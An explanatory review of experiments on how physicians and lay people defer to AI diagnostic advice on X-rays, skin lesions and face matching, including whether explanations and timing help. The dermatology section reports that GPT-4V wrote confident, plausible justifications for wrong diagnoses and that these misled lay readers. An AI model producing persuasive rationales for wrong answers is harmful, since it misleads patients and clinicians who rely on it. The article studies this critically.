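In 2021, Gaube and colleagues tested whether physicians treat advice differently when they think a machine produced it. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often review chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI system and others read that they came from an experienced radiologist. Everyone got correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

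Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. Both groups were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Since nobody worked without advice, these gaps combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. The gaps were large in two cases that depended on areas where readers often miss disease, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

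About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases in which they received wrong advice, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the people who got both wrong "susceptible", although some of them might have made the same mistakes without advice. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible.

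In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians suggested diagnoses with or without a mark on the X-ray showing the abnormality. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The published analysis did not test whether the two gains differed, so it is weak evidence that marks help less specialised physicians more.

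All the advice in the follow-up was correct, so anything that made it more convincing would have raised accuracy. The results therefore can't show whether a mark helps a physician check the suggestion or only makes it more persuasive. A persuasive mark in the wrong place could do harm.

### The design of the skin disease experiment

The most detailed evidence on wrong advice comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a December 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last author. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below come from the preprint.

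The researchers ran two studies. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them.

The second study gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The same task was given to 320 medical students, which let the researchers compare levels of training.

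Participants saw one of four kinds of assistance:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with nothing else
- the diagnosis with a heat map
- the diagnosis with similar images that carried the same label
- the diagnosis with a short written explanation from a language model

The researchers' own image model made the diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the language model, was then given the image and the diagnosis and instructed to explain the reasons for it. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still generated an explanation supporting it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

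They also varied when people saw the AI's suggestion. Everyone made two decisions per image. In the human-first groups, people diagnosed each image alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the AI-first groups, people diagnosed each image with the suggestion showing, then reviewed their answer with it hidden.

### Language-model explanations for lay people

Lay people were right on 69.7% of images without the AI and 75.8% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

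The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had the AI's advice.

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Because it was right on 10 of every 12 images, the benefit outweighed the harm:

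(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points

If the gains and losses stayed the same, an AI with these explanations would make lay people less accurate once it was right on fewer than about 61% of images. This is only a rough guide, because people might trust a worse system less.

Compared with the plain diagnosis, written explanations raised accuracy more when the AI was right and lowered it more when the AI was wrong, but neither difference was significant separately. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was significantly larger with written explanations than with the diagnosis alone, by 11 points (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that the explanations made people follow the AI more closely, whether or not it was right.

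In one of the preprint's examples, the model had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V noted that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a tutorial before the experiment had taught participants to look for it. Someone with no other knowledge of skin cancer would have had little reason to doubt the explanation. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented features and more often cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

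The quality of an explanation also seemed to matter less when it was written. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. Among those they rated poorly, written ones raised accuracy more than heat maps or similar images did when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

### Physicians and medical students

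Physicians improved far more with AI than lay people did. Their top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which their first-choice diagnosis was right, rose by 21.5 points on average. The plain diagnosis produced the largest gain, at 25.8 points, and written explanations the smallest, at 17.7, although the difference was not significant. Written explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own answers, because their confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without AI.

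Specialists may get more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy when the AI's predictions came with explanations and 79.9% with the predictions alone. The difference was small but significant, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in the skin disease experiment, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's errors. But the physicians' top-1 accuracy without AI was only 11.5%, so it could not fall much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without lowering the score. Lay people, by contrast, chose between two answers, so whenever wrong advice changed an answer, it made a correct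 answer wrong.

Comparing physicians with medical students avoids the difference in difficulty. Xu and colleagues classed people as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). The share was also lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease.

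This measure has a weakness, because it counts people who couldn't have diagnosed the images anyway. Someone with an 11.5% chance of naming each disease would miss two images in a row about 78% of the time without AI. Some of the difference between students and physicians could therefore reflect skill rather than willingness to follow the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%.

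The experiment also bears on Ghassemi's concern with bias. The researchers had trained their models to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and the gap in lay people's accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.3 points to 1.7 with AI help. That change was not statistically significant, nor was the corresponding change for physicians. The researchers had also picked images on which the AI would do well. The physicians' model had averaged 48% in testing on the four main conditions, compared with the 79% that participants experienced. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI that was right 47% of the time widened the gap between skin tones in physicians' diagnoses.

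### Seeing the AI's answer first

More people were deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points. It was not significant for any single kind of assistance, but all four estimates were increases, which makes a real effect more plausible than any one result would alone.

The largest increase, 19.0 points, was among physicians who received written explanations, but it is poor evidence. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to roughly four physicians. After adjustment for other characteristics, it shrank to 12.1 points (95% interval −4.4 to 28.6, p = 0.150).

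Order also made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people (p = 0.650) or physicians (p = 0.572). The AI was right about four times in five, so following it more often would not necessarily lower average accuracy, even if it led to more mistakes on the images the AI got wrong.

Xu and colleagues call their findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, and Xu told Columbia DBMI that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. The results don't fully support either statement.

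### Why clinicians did better than in the hotline experiment

In the 2022 experiment, biased instructions swayed clinicians about as much as non-experts, so it is unclear why the physicians seemed to resist wrong diagnoses. Nobody has tested the possible reasons against each other, so the explanations below are inferences.

Expertise may be part of the answer. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggested to Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. Medical training covers rashes but offers much less help in choosing between an ambulance and the police, so clinicians may have approached the hotline task more like lay people.

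The timing of the advice may also have contributed. The physicians who resisted it were in the human-first groups and had already written down a diagnosis, while hotline participants read the advice before choosing. Physicians in the 2021 X-ray experiment also saw advice from the start, and even radiologists did much worse when it was wrong. But timing had no effect on final accuracy, which suggests that it was not the main reason.

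The difference in measurement seems at least as important. A hotline participant had two options, so the researchers could see every shift towards the police. In the skin disease experiment, top-1 accuracy stayed the same when a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. If the researchers had counted how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer, the two groups of clinicians might have looked more alike.

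### Ghassemi's view in 2026 and the human-first proposal

Ghassemi told Zewe that good AI can improve performance in some health settings, but that this benefit has to be weighed against deference to the AI, which can lead to more error. She said non-experts did better because they relied on the models more, and that the overall result was positive only because her team had been able to train very good models. She wants AI to build users' skills or fill gaps where they miss subtle signs of disease. Otherwise, she warned, "users can't recover" when the model is wrong.

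In an interview with GBH earlier that year, Ghassemi had raised the related question of whether AI should draft text for doctors to edit, as speech-to-text systems now do with clinical notes, or check doctors' own work for possible mistakes. Drafting is AI-first, since the doctor starts from the machine's version. Ghassemi called the choice a policy question and did not settle it, but she criticised hospitals for choosing systems mainly to save time and money.

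Zewe describes a proposed form of checking in which users would have to give their own diagnosis before the AI suggested other conditions to consider. Xu and colleagues tested only part of this proposal, because their AI gave a single diagnosis rather than a list of alternatives.

A study of face matching gives some idea of what such a rule might do. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked lay people in Germany whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. The last author, Susanne Gaube, led the X-ray experiments and had suggested in 2021 that giving advice only on request might reduce over-reliance.

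The first experiment, with 80 participants, tested that idea. People asked for advice on about 27% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better than when the advice always appeared with the photographs. Without advice, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but made more of their own. A second experiment, with 77 participants, always showed the AI's answer and offered a similarity score on request. That made no significant difference to accuracy either.

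The third experiment, with 86 participants, came closest to the human-first proposal. People first judged each pair on their own and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were right on 93.2% of pairs, significantly more than without AI but not significantly more than when the AI's answer appeared from the start.

People often kept their first answer when the AI disagreed with it. They did so 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. If they and the AI had made the same mistake, they saw no advice, so nothing prompted them to look again. This is partly why they did significantly worse on the pairs the AI got wrong than when they saw its answer from the start, although each set of 40 pairs contained only three that the AI got wrong.

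Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people more likely to miss out on correct advice. They think this trade-off may be worthwhile in high-risk work such as health care, where some scepticism is useful, but that rejecting correct advice becomes the bigger concern when an algorithm is much more accurate than its users. This was the case in the skin disease experiment, where the AI was right on about 79% of cases and the physicians alone were right on 11.5%. A rule that made physicians hold on to their first diagnosis could do more harm than the AI's errors, though those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice ended up about as accurate there as the rest.
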